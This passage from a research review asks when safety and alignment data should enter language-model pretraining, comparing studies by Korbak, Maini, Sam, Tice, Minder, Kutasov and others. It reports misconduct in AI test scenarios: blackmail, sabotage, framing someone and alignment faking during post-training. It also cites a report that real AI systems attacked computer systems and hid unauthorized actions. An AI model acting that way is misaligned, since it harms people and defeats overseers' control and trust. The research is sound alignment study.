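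Du and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training greatly changed the refusal direction but not the truthfulness direction, and the pretrained refusal direction was generally a poor guide to the finished model's behavior. Whether a direction from pretraining remains useful therefore depends on what it represents.

Reblitz-Richardson also examined which information affects refusal in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. The method was to copy parts of the hidden states from one request to the other and measure how far this shifted the model's internal signals for refusal and moral judgment. Copying a broad set of 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgment, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single direction for harm reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend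 more on a representation of harm than on wider moral content.

The sample is small, and the confidence interval for a closely related comparison between refusal and judgment included zero. In one test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most clearly ill-intentioned requests, so the result is more about internal signals than behavior.

Results varied across other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar test reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, which suggests that refusal in that model draws on broad moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to settle the question. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, looked more like OLMo-3, but that evidence is only correlational. These models differ in size, training data and post-training, so the comparison can't show why refusal in Llama is more closely tied to moral judgment.

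## Training runs that vary when safety data is introduced

Adding safety data to pretraining can make a finished model behave better, but researchers have not found a single best time to introduce it. In the most closely matched comparison, models that received the data from the start followed a set of written principles more closely than models that received it only near the end, but were no better at resisting harmful requests. In most other experiments, models that received safety data earlier also received more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate.

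These experiments don't date concepts. Researchers change the training text at different points and then test how the finished model behaves.

### Safety data throughout or only at the end

In an early test, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*) trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. An automatic classifier scored each sentence for offensive content. In the method that worked best overall, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on its score. The model still learned from offensive sentences, but as text that follows the "bad" marker. To get clean text from the finished model, the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

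Korbak and colleagues then tested whether this kind of training could start later. They used it for a whole run, for the last half, or for the last tenth. In one task, models had to avoid producing personal information such as names and email addresses. Models trained this way throughout produced about 1.3 such items per 1,000 characters of text, compared with 1.8 when the training covered only the last half and 2.3 when it covered only the last tenth. Starting at the beginning also worked best for avoiding offensive text and writing tidy computer code.

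However, the models that started this training late received only half or a tenth as much of it. Korbak and colleagues closely link alignment to the amount of feedback a model receives, so the difference in results may have little to do with timing. A model with markers only in the first half of training would have helped settle this, but they did not train one.

#### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

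Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and made more extensive changes to the training text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used four kinds of intervention:

- **Rephrasing:** A language model rewrites moderately harmful text, keeping the facts but explaining why the subject is sensitive. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
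- **Refusal examples:** The most harmful pages become dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative.
- **Moral education:** A language model turns these dialogues into articles that explain the ethical lesson, in the style of an educational website.
- **Harm tags:** A special marker appears at random points in harmful text, at about 5% of positions, so the model learns to predict the marker where text is harmful.

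The harm tags can also be used to guide what the finished model writes. In ordinary sampling, the model picks each next token at random from the most probable ones. With a method called SafeBeam, it develops several continuations at once. At each step, the program checks how likely the harm tag is to come next in each continuation, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the remaining continuations.

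Maini and colleagues compared the interventions by measuring how often models complied with harmful requests after instruction tuning, and again after further training on math problems. Before the math training, all the models complied with almost none of the requests. The math training was unrelated to safety, but it undid much of the earlier safety training in the models with ordinary pretraining.

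| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal examples | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe than training on the unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful text it has never seen. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but that gain was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for refusal examples. The additions were also cumulative, so these figures don't show how well moral education would work alone.

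The full recipe, with harm tags and SafeBeam, reduced compliance to about 8% of the requests. When the researchers instead pretrained a model normally and introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, it complied with about 30%. The comparison is uneven because the model with tags in pretraining also received them during instruction tuning. It probably also had the rephrased text, refusals and moral lessons, since its result matches the full recipe's.

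### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Several of the same researchers later varied when safety interventions began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, mainly educational web pages, code and mathematics. The interventions began after 0%, 20% (120 billion tokens) or 60% (360 billion tokens) of the run and continued to the end. Before that, the models trained only on text rated safe. A comparison model received only safe text throughout.

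The researchers ran one version of the experiment with all the interventions and another without the harm tags. They tested each model at three stages. Right after pretraining, the model was given the opening of a harmful text to continue. After instruction tuning, which included some refusals, it received harmful requests. It received them again after training for one pass on a set of grade-school math problems.

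| Stage | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After math training | 0% or 20% | 0% |

The effects of timing were clearest after the math training. For ordinary sampling at this stage, Sam and colleagues single out the 20% start in their discussion, though they also describe 0% as beneficial. Overall, they conclude that earlier interventions generally produce more robust models. This fits the SafeBeam results well but describes ordinary sampling poorly, because starting at 20% often worked best there and even 60% did well at two of the three stages.

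The researchers also tested robustness by using a program to optimize text that would make the model comply, then adding that text to each request. With ordinary sampling, the point at which safety data was introduced made no noticeable difference. With SafeBeam, the models that started safety data at 20% or 60% held up best. This differed from the other SafeBeam results, so the best starting point depended on the test even when the decoding method was the same.

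Introducing safety data early did little harm in other respects. The interventions barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 0% or 20% were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused harmless requests somewhat more often, but the answers they did give were more often helpful.

Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data may compete with basic learning if it comes too early, leaving the model with shallow rules about what to avoid. Once the model has stable representations of language and the world, it might connect the same data to them, and what it learns might be harder to undo. SafeBeam, by contrast, depends on the model reliably associating the tag with harmful text, and reinforcing that association throughout training could help.

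The paper presents these as hypotheses. If the first were right, it would support waiting for the relevant concepts to form before introducing safety data. But a start at 20% of training comes after 120 billion tokens, far more than OLMo-2 1B needed before probes could detect moral vocabulary and moral context, so it can't show how long the wait would have to be.

#### Separating safe from harmful text

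The researchers also trained linear probes to distinguish safe from harmful web text, using the hidden state at the last token. Without harm tags, models that received safety data earlier separated the two kinds of text slightly better. With tags, the model that received safety data from 0% separated them much more clearly than those that received it later. Results were similar in the first and middle layers, though the separation was greatest in the last layer.

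This could mean that early safety data gives a model a sharper concept of harm, but the probe's labels came from the same safety scoring that Maini and colleagues used to build the interventions. Training a model to predict the tag therefore taught it almost the same distinction that the probe tested, and the model that started at 0% had the most of this training. Harmful web pages also use different words from safe ones, and the study doesn't report how well a classifier could separate them by words alone.

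The 0% start gave the best separation, but with ordinary sampling, the later starts were safer both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. In this case, the distinction was easier to detect in the hidden states without having more influence on what the model wrote.

#### More time also means more safety data

Models whose safety interventions started later also received less safety data. If the mix stayed the same once the interventions began, a model that started them 60% of the way through training received only 40% as much safety data as one that started at 0%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the main effects were not monotonic, meaning that models with more safety data were not consistently safer.

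With ordinary sampling, later starts often did better despite having less safety data, so a larger amount of data can't explain their advantage. It could explain the SafeBeam results, since the model that started at 0% saw the most tagged text. A moderate amount of safety data might also work better than a large amount, which would produce a non-monotonic pattern even if timing had no effect.

The design has other limits. Every intervention lasted until the end of training, so models that started earlier also had longer exposure, and no model received safety data early and then went without it. Each start time also appears to have been tested with only one pretraining run. For ordinary sampling, the researchers generated answers five times, but this doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the model again. The gap between starts at 20% and 60% could therefore be partly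 due to chance.

A stricter experiment would give every model the same amount of safety data in blocks of equal length, placed near the beginning, middle or end of training. The models could then all finish with the same ordinary text, so that the late group would not benefit just from having seen the safety data most recently.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Other researchers have added text about how AI systems behave instead of text about harmful requests. They reason that a model learns from news, fiction and research what an AI assistant is likely to do, and may later act the same way.

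In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion more. In some runs, about 1% of the text was invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want. In one test scenario, the AI must decide whether its successor will follow the developers' goals or its own.

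Before post-training, the model chose the misaligned action on 45% of questions when trained without the invented documents and 9% when trained with them. On questions about situations the documents were not written to cover, the figure fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the two figures to 31% and 22%.

Tice and colleagues then added the documents at different stages:

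| When the model received the documents | Invented text | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion tokens | 13.2% |
| In the final 1% of training | 0.5 billion tokens | 15.2% |

Another model received 0.5 billion tokens of the documents only during midtraining, the last 9% of its training before post-training. In tests before post-training, inserting the documents later had a larger effect. After post-training, the model that received the documents throughout did best, but it beat the model that received them at the very end by only about two percentage points.

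Starting late achieved nearly the same result with about a tenth of the data, which strengthens the case for it. The two-point difference is hard to interpret because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds. They conclude that developers can train an existing model on such documents without pretraining it again.

#### The same reflections early or late

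A later experiment removes the largest difference in the amount of safety data, and its results favor starting early on several measures. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents in the training text. In each comment, an imagined assistant reflects on what it has just read in light of a constitution, a written statement of the values it should hold. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the comments wouldn't appear only next to harmful material.

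The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One received the comments throughout pretraining. Another received them only in midtraining, which here means the final stage of pretraining. A third received them in both periods, and two comparison models received none. All five then had the same post-training, in which the assistant answered users in the same reflective voice.

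The researchers gave the late model its annotated documents again in midtraining but trained it only to predict the comments, so that the early and late models learned to predict exactly the same tokens. The late model read the documents a second time as context, which should if anything have given it an advantage.

The early model was better at picking the one answer out of four that complied with the constitution, especially on harder questions. It also made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. In one of these, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The late model did no better on the dilemmas than models that had never seen the comments. Out of 16 values, the early model's choices across the dilemmas most strongly favored truthfulness and justice, while those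 of the late model and the comparison models most strongly favored learning and creativity.

All the models trained with comments resisted harmful requests better than those trained without them, but on this measure the late model did better than the early one. Minder and colleagues suggest that having seen the comments recently may strengthen the refusals learned in post-training. The model that received the comments in both periods did well on all these measures, though it had twice as much training on the comments.

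The early model's advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens) and 19 points in the larger one. Early training may matter more for larger models, but the two experiments also differ in training length, and two results are too few to establish a trend.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting early, because the early model received its comments throughout the run, while the late model received them all in the final stage. Spacing the comments out could help the model apply the same values to many kinds of text, whether or not they began at the first token. Training a model on evenly spaced comments that start 10% or 20% of the way through the run would help show whether the very beginning matters. The early model's advantage also shrank when the answers used in post-training didn't match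 the voice of the comments.

The matched comparison seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents work nearly as well. One possible reason is that the two studies taught different things. An expectation, learned from stories, that AI systems usually cooperate with their developers may be easy to add late, while a habit of judging all sorts of text by certain values may take longer to acquire. The two groups also used different tests and post-training, and neither tried both kinds of text in the same model.

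Outside safety research, Liu, Neubig and Xiong varied when models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters first received specialized text, such as code and math. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), they conclude that an earlier start is better when the post-training data is less like the original pretraining text. If the same holds for safety data, refusal dialogues and moral stories could have different best start times.

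### Changing the content at a fixed time

The content of the added text can matter even when its timing stays the same. Reblitz-Richardson continued training copies of an early OLMo-2 1B checkpoint on different kinds of text. Training on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong" left the model with a slightly more fragile moral distinction than training on fables or neutral prose did, although probe accuracy was about the same.

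The three texts were short, with 500,000 tokens of statements, 247,000 of fables and 420,000 of neutral prose. The model's average prediction error fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the statements, but only from 4.3 to 4.0 on the fables and from 5.0 to 4.4 on the prose. Learning to predict the moral statements much better did not make the underlying distinction more robust.

All three copies started from the same checkpoint, so the experiment can't show whether moral text works better early or late in training. Repeating it from steps 10,000 and 36,000 would be a small test of timing that needs little compute. Researchers would also need to continue ordinary pretraining afterwards, because a difference that disappears within a few billion tokens would be of little use to a developer.

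#### Teaching reasons after pretraining

In much larger models, late training can still change behavior in unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced its average misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%.

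When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The same improvement came from training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, so the improvement is better evidence that the model had learned something general. A model trained on them also did better on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior.

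Text that resembles pretraining material helped too. Kutasov and colleagues gave pretrained models further training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well. With a large enough collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

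The researchers think the original misconduct came from gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They think that in other kinds of situations, the model relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude. If they are right, pretraining has a lasting influence on conduct, but developers can still change much of it afterwards. The study did not include models that received the same documents earlier, so it can't show whether introducing them earlier would have worked better.

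Several other groups have also added alignment documents between pretraining and post-training:

- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents that discuss how a model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had read before it.
- *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a similar stage that combines safety examples with general reasoning.
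- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary tests of documents like those of Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

The experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) vary the amount of alignment midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in three existing models. The researchers mixed the alignment documents in equal parts with ordinary pretraining text and always introduced them at the same stage, after pretraining, so the experiments compare amounts and not start times.

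## Arguments from the timing of concepts to the timing of alignment

Developers can't yet use the timing of moral concept formation to decide when to begin alignment training. In OLMo-2 1B, the moral distinctions measured so far became detectable within about the first 20 billion tokens. The main experiment on delayed safety data introduced the data after 120 or 360 billion tokens, probably long after such distinctions had formed, so it can't show whether starting before a concept forms would help or harm.

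Researchers have nevertheless suggested reasons to wait before starting alignment, to start it at once, and to leave it until late. There is also a good case that the timing of concepts matters little, because models that already have moral concepts often fail to act on them.

### Waiting until the concept exists

The argument for delaying alignment training until a model has formed the relevant concepts has two premises. The first is that alignment training teaches a model to treat some things differently from others, for example to help plan a surprise party but not a fraud. The second is that a model can't learn to treat two things differently until it can tell them apart. If both are true, safety data that comes too early is wasted, or teaches a crude substitute such as avoiding certain words.

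Sam and colleagues suggest a version of this to explain why delayed safety data often worked better with ordinary sampling, but their hypothesis is about general knowledge of language and the world, not moral concepts in particular.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the distinction has to come first. A model learns to separate two kinds of text when this improves its predictions, so seeing refusals after harmful requests could teach it to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the same study, the models trained on safety data from the start separated safe from harmful text best, though partly because their training had included nearly the same distinction.

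One result from Tice and colleagues suggests that existing concepts help post-training. They trained a model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. Right after pretraining, it chose the misaligned action more often than the baseline model (51% against 45%). After identical post-training, it chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make the behavior easier for post-training to target. But they ran each version only once. The baseline model's training data also included plenty about AI systems, so the result doesn't show what happens when a concept is missing altogether.

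Even if both premises hold, the wait for basic moral distinctions would be short, since twenty billion tokens is only 0.5% of OLMo-2 1B's main stage of pretraining. The wait could be much longer for other abilities that some moral judgments need, such as tracking false beliefs, where OLMo 2 did better than chance only after 12.5% of pretraining. If a concept also has to respond to steering before training can use it, the wait could be longer still, since steering toward anger began to work in CrystalCoder only 68% of the way through. The starting date therefore depends on the concept and on what counts as having it.

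### Comparing the start times with the onsets

Sam and colleagues trained their models on 600 billion tokens. If moral concepts formed in those models after about as much text as in OLMo-2 1B, both delayed starts came well after the onsets:

| Start of safety data | Text seen before the start | Compared with onset for loaded words (2 billion tokens) | Compared with leveling off for moral context (20 billion tokens) |
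|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Before | Before |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 60 times as late | 6 times as late |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 180 times as late | 18 times as late |

The model that started at 0% doesn't isolate the effect of early data either, because its safety data continued to the end. Only about 3% of its training would have come before accuracy on moral context leveled off. Compared with the model that started at 20%, it received safety data for an extra 120 billion tokens, 100 billion of them after accuracy leveled off. Any difference between the two models could be due entirely to those 100 billion tokens.

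The calculation assumes that the onsets carry over to these models, in which nobody has measured them. The models are similar in size to OLMo-2 1B (1.7 billion parameters), but the delayed models trained only on text rated safe until their safety data began. Such text may contain fewer descriptions of cruelty and betrayal, which could postpone the onsets. Still, accuracy on moral context would have to level off six times as late to reach even the 20% start.

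Other experiments don't fill the gap. Minder and colleagues added comments from the first token, but spread them over 500 billion tokens. On the same assumption, only about 0.4% of the comments came before the onset for loaded words and 4% before moral context leveled off. The early model's better choices in moral dilemmas are evidence for training on values throughout pretraining, but they provide almost no evidence about the first few billion tokens.

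The much shorter runs by Korbak and colleagues come closest to the right period. They lasted 3.3 billion tokens, so alignment training began at about 1.7 billion tokens when it covered only the last half of the run, and at about 3 billion when it covered only the last tenth. OLMo-2 1B distinguished loaded words by 2 billion tokens, which falls between these two starting points. But the models that started alignment training earlier also received more of it, and the runs ended before moral context would have leveled off.

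### Starting while the concept forms

Minder and colleagues argue for starting alignment at the first token of pretraining. They reason that what a model learns early tends to persist, and that values added after pretraining may be only a thin layer over habits the model already has. If early structure persists, the best time to shape a moral concept would be while it is forming.

Some writers on AI safety go further and propose a moral curriculum. The model would first train on basic ideas such as harm, trust and deception, then on more varied cases of them, and only later on conflicts between values. Novels, news and history are full of promises and betrayals, so a model that recognized these early might learn more from the rest of its training. This is plausible, but no experiment has tested such a curriculum.

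#### Critical learning periods

Much of the support for the idea that early training persists comes from research on critical periods. In animals and people, a critical period is a window early in life when missing or distorted input, such as from poor vision, can cause permanent impairment. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a similar effect in image-recognition networks. The researchers trained networks first on blurred or otherwise degraded images, then on normal ones. If the switch came too late, performance did not fully recover, however long training continued.

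The networks were most sensitive when accuracy would normally rise fastest. By analogy, OLMo-2 1B would be most sensitive to moral content between about 2 and 20 billion tokens into training.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the same pattern in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, so critical periods don't require biological aging. Some of these networks had two competing input pathways, like a pair of eyes, and an early deficit in one affected everything the network later learned. The effect was stronger in deeper networks and depended on the structure of the data.

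Two recent experiments found effects of early data in language models:

- In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters spent the first half of training on English or on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The models that started with something other than English ended up worse at predicting English. They also seem to have seen less English in total, so this may not be purely an effect of order.
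- In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), researchers gave models abstract, non-linguistic training data before, during or after ordinary pretraining. The models later answered questions best if they had received this data first. Adding it partway through helped less, and adding it at the end gave no average improvement.

#### Limits of the comparison

Critical periods in neural networks may depend on the training method. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the original effect and then almost eliminated it by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network. A network can evidently regain its ability to change after a critical period.

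The same work shows that starting training on only part of the clean data can also act as a deficit. If that were true of language models, starting the delayed runs on only safe text might itself have done lasting harm.

A larger problem is that most of these experiments show the harm of bad or missing input, not a lasting benefit from extra good input during the same period. Ordinary pretraining text isn't obviously deficient in moral content, since OLMo-2 1B learned to detect such content without special help.

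Model size may matter as well. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* links a model's sensitivity to early data with having too little capacity for the amount it must learn. Elgaar and Amiri found that the differences between training orders shrank as models grew. The effects of timing might therefore be weaker in much larger models. Minder and colleagues' results point the other way, since early values helped more in their larger experiment, though that experiment also used more text.

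Research on which data matters at each stage offers only indirect support. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much different kinds of text move a model toward its final parameters. Literature contributed most noticeably early in pretraining, and difficult texts mainly in the middle. Stories might therefore be a good way to teach values early, but the study didn't measure moral learning.

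The only experiment that adds moral text near a measured moral onset is too small to settle the question. In Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of fables, moral statements and Darwin's prose, each copy of the model trained for 1,000 steps, each with two passages of 1,024 tokens. The total was about 2 million tokens, roughly as much text as one ordinary step of pretraining.

#### Do early values last?

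Minder and colleagues provide better evidence on persistence. They trained their finished models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. All the models then followed the constitution less well and made worse choices in moral dilemmas, but those that had received comments from the start still outperformed the others. They also did so when the researchers removed the refusal-linked direction from the models' hidden states.

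In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, while a model that had never seen the comments didn't cite it at all. The assistant therefore kept some of what the early model learned in pretraining, even though post-training didn't teach it again.

The benefits of the early start did not clearly extend to refusals. After the chemistry training, compliance with a set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%.

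Persistence would also make early mistakes hard to remove, and a developer who later revised the early values might have to repeat all of pretraining.

### Acting late

There are three reasons to do alignment training near the end. Recent training strongly influences behavior, post-training can redirect habits from pretraining, and a late stage takes much less compute to repeat when a developer finds a better method. Tice and colleagues support the practical argument with their finding that documents added at the very end of training were nearly as effective as documents added throughout.

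One can hold this view without knowing when concepts form, because every basic moral distinction measured so far is detectable long before pretraining ends. It is compatible with the argument for waiting, and conventional alignment schedules already satisfy both.

But later training can displace what a model has recently learned. In the chemistry experiment, training on a harmless subject weakened every model's resistance to harmful requests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tried to teach a model compassion for animals, raises the concern that later training will erase values learned in midtraining. Repetition may be an easy remedy. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material, compliance with harmful requests returned to about 2% in all the models. If recency is what matters, developers need to include alignment data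 in every later stage.

Late training also seems to work best in the situations it covers. In other situations, a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining, as Kutasov and colleagues suggest and as earlier research cited by Tice and colleagues found. Tice and colleagues also raise the more speculative risk that a model entering post-training with bad goals might recognize that developers are trying to change them and pretend to comply. Better values at the start of post-training could reduce this risk, which is a reason to begin alignment before post-training, though not necessarily at the very start of pretraining.

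Some kinds of post-training barely change a model's values. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. A larger share made models better at resisting harmful requests but had little effect on how well they followed the constitution or chose in dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues, however, improved conduct in dilemmas late in training by using examples that explained the reasons for good behavior. The kind of examples developers add late in training may therefore matter more than the quantity.

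### Concepts that don't control behavior

If models that already understand cruelty and deception still act badly, the main problem is getting that understanding to guide their behavior. The timing of concepts may then matter little, because moving alignment training to just before or just after a concept forms would not address that problem.

Recent experience at Anthropic supports the premise. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Models this capable can presumably distinguish an attack from legitimate work. Lindsey doesn't discuss when concepts form, so the conclusion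 about timing requires a further inference.

Kutasov and colleagues give a clear example of narrow learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on invented dilemmas resembling a blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The quality of the training examples also made a large difference. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite the advice in their examples to fit its constitution. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, about nineteen times as high. Both versions of the examples were used at the same stage of training, so timing can't explain the gap.

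Smaller models show the same separation between representing a moral distinction and acting on it. In OLMo-3 7B, moral directions from pretraining survived post-training, but the direction linked to refusal had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model.

Alignment training may still generalize poorly because it comes late, as Minder and colleagues believe. Their early model did better on dilemmas that the comments had not targeted, a kind of generalization that late training often fails to produce. But this advantage depended on post-training that connected the values learned early to the assistant's behavior by having the assistant use the same reflective voice as the comments.

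On onsets, the skeptical view fits the evidence best so far. The known failures involve models trained far past the point where basic moral distinctions appear, and nobody has traced such a failure to alignment data coming before or after an onset.

### An experiment around a measured onset

A direct test would give models the same safety data before, during and after a measured onset. Researchers would first need to find the onset in the model they plan to use, through a pilot run that saves checkpoints every 50 or 100 steps. OLMo-2 1B's early checkpoints, at about 2 billion tokens apart, are too widely spaced to place data reliably before the onset for loaded words.

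Suppose the pilot confirmed the dates from OLMo-2 1B. In runs of 600 billion tokens, each model could receive 100 million tokens of safety data, mixed into a single block of 1 billion:

| Position of the block | Tokens already seen | State of the moral distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 0 | Neither is detectable |
| During formation | 7 billion | Loaded words are detectable, and moral context is improving |
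| After formation | 40 billion | Both have leveled off |

All the models would then continue training on the same ordinary text and have the same post-training. The blocks end between 559 and 599 billion tokens before the end of pretraining, so differences in recency would be small. The comparisons would be a model trained without safety data and one trained with the same amount of safety data as the others, spread evenly over the run. Researchers should repeat each version with several random seeds.

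The learning rate usually rises at the start of pretraining and later falls, so identical data could have different effects at different times. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* offers one solution. It paused ordinary pretraining for each block of abstract data, trained on that block with separate settings, and then resumed where it had stopped. The amounts of data also have to be matched by the number of tokens the model learns to predict. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the one trained on conversations learned from 0.19 million.

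A harder problem is that a model without moral concepts also has very limited language ability. If the earliest block failed, either the missing concepts or the limited language ability could be the reason. To separate the two, researchers could invent a norm, such as a fictional society's rule against lending tools at night, and train some models on text explaining it from the start and others only after 50 billion tokens. If both groups received safety data that relies on the norm at 40 billion tokens, only the first group would already have the concept, but their language ability would be about the same.

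The tests should cover unfamiliar dilemmas and harmful requests, both before and after training on an unrelated subject. If data given before the concept's onset worked as well as data given later, there would be no reason to wait for the concept to form. If data given while the concept was forming had a lasting advantage, that would be the first good evidence of a critical period for moral content. If all the blocks had equal effects, or if no effects lasted, the onset would be a poor guide to when to give alignment data.

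### What children's development can add

Sam and colleagues compare delaying safety data to human education, in which people often learn language and arithmetic before studying wars and tragedies. That order may reflect what adults consider suitable for children as much as what children can understand. Parents also don't wait for moral concepts to form before talking about right and wrong. Caretakers use "should" and "must" with young children, which, if anything, resembles introducing norms before and while a concept forms.

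The comparison with children can't support a schedule for training models, because word frequency affects when small language models learn words far more than it affects when children learn them. A model in pretraining also gets no moral guidance about its own conduct.

Research on forgotten first languages offers a closer parallel. People adopted abroad as young children can lose their first language and still keep traces of it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that kept similar traces after switching abruptly from one language to another, although their capacity to learn did not decline with age. It argues that the order of experience should be the default explanation for such effects, and that anyone who proposes a biological window must show what it adds. This makes it more plausible that early moral training could have lasting effects on a model. But the traces remained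 after the models had stopped using their first language, so early learning can last without continuing to guide what a model does.
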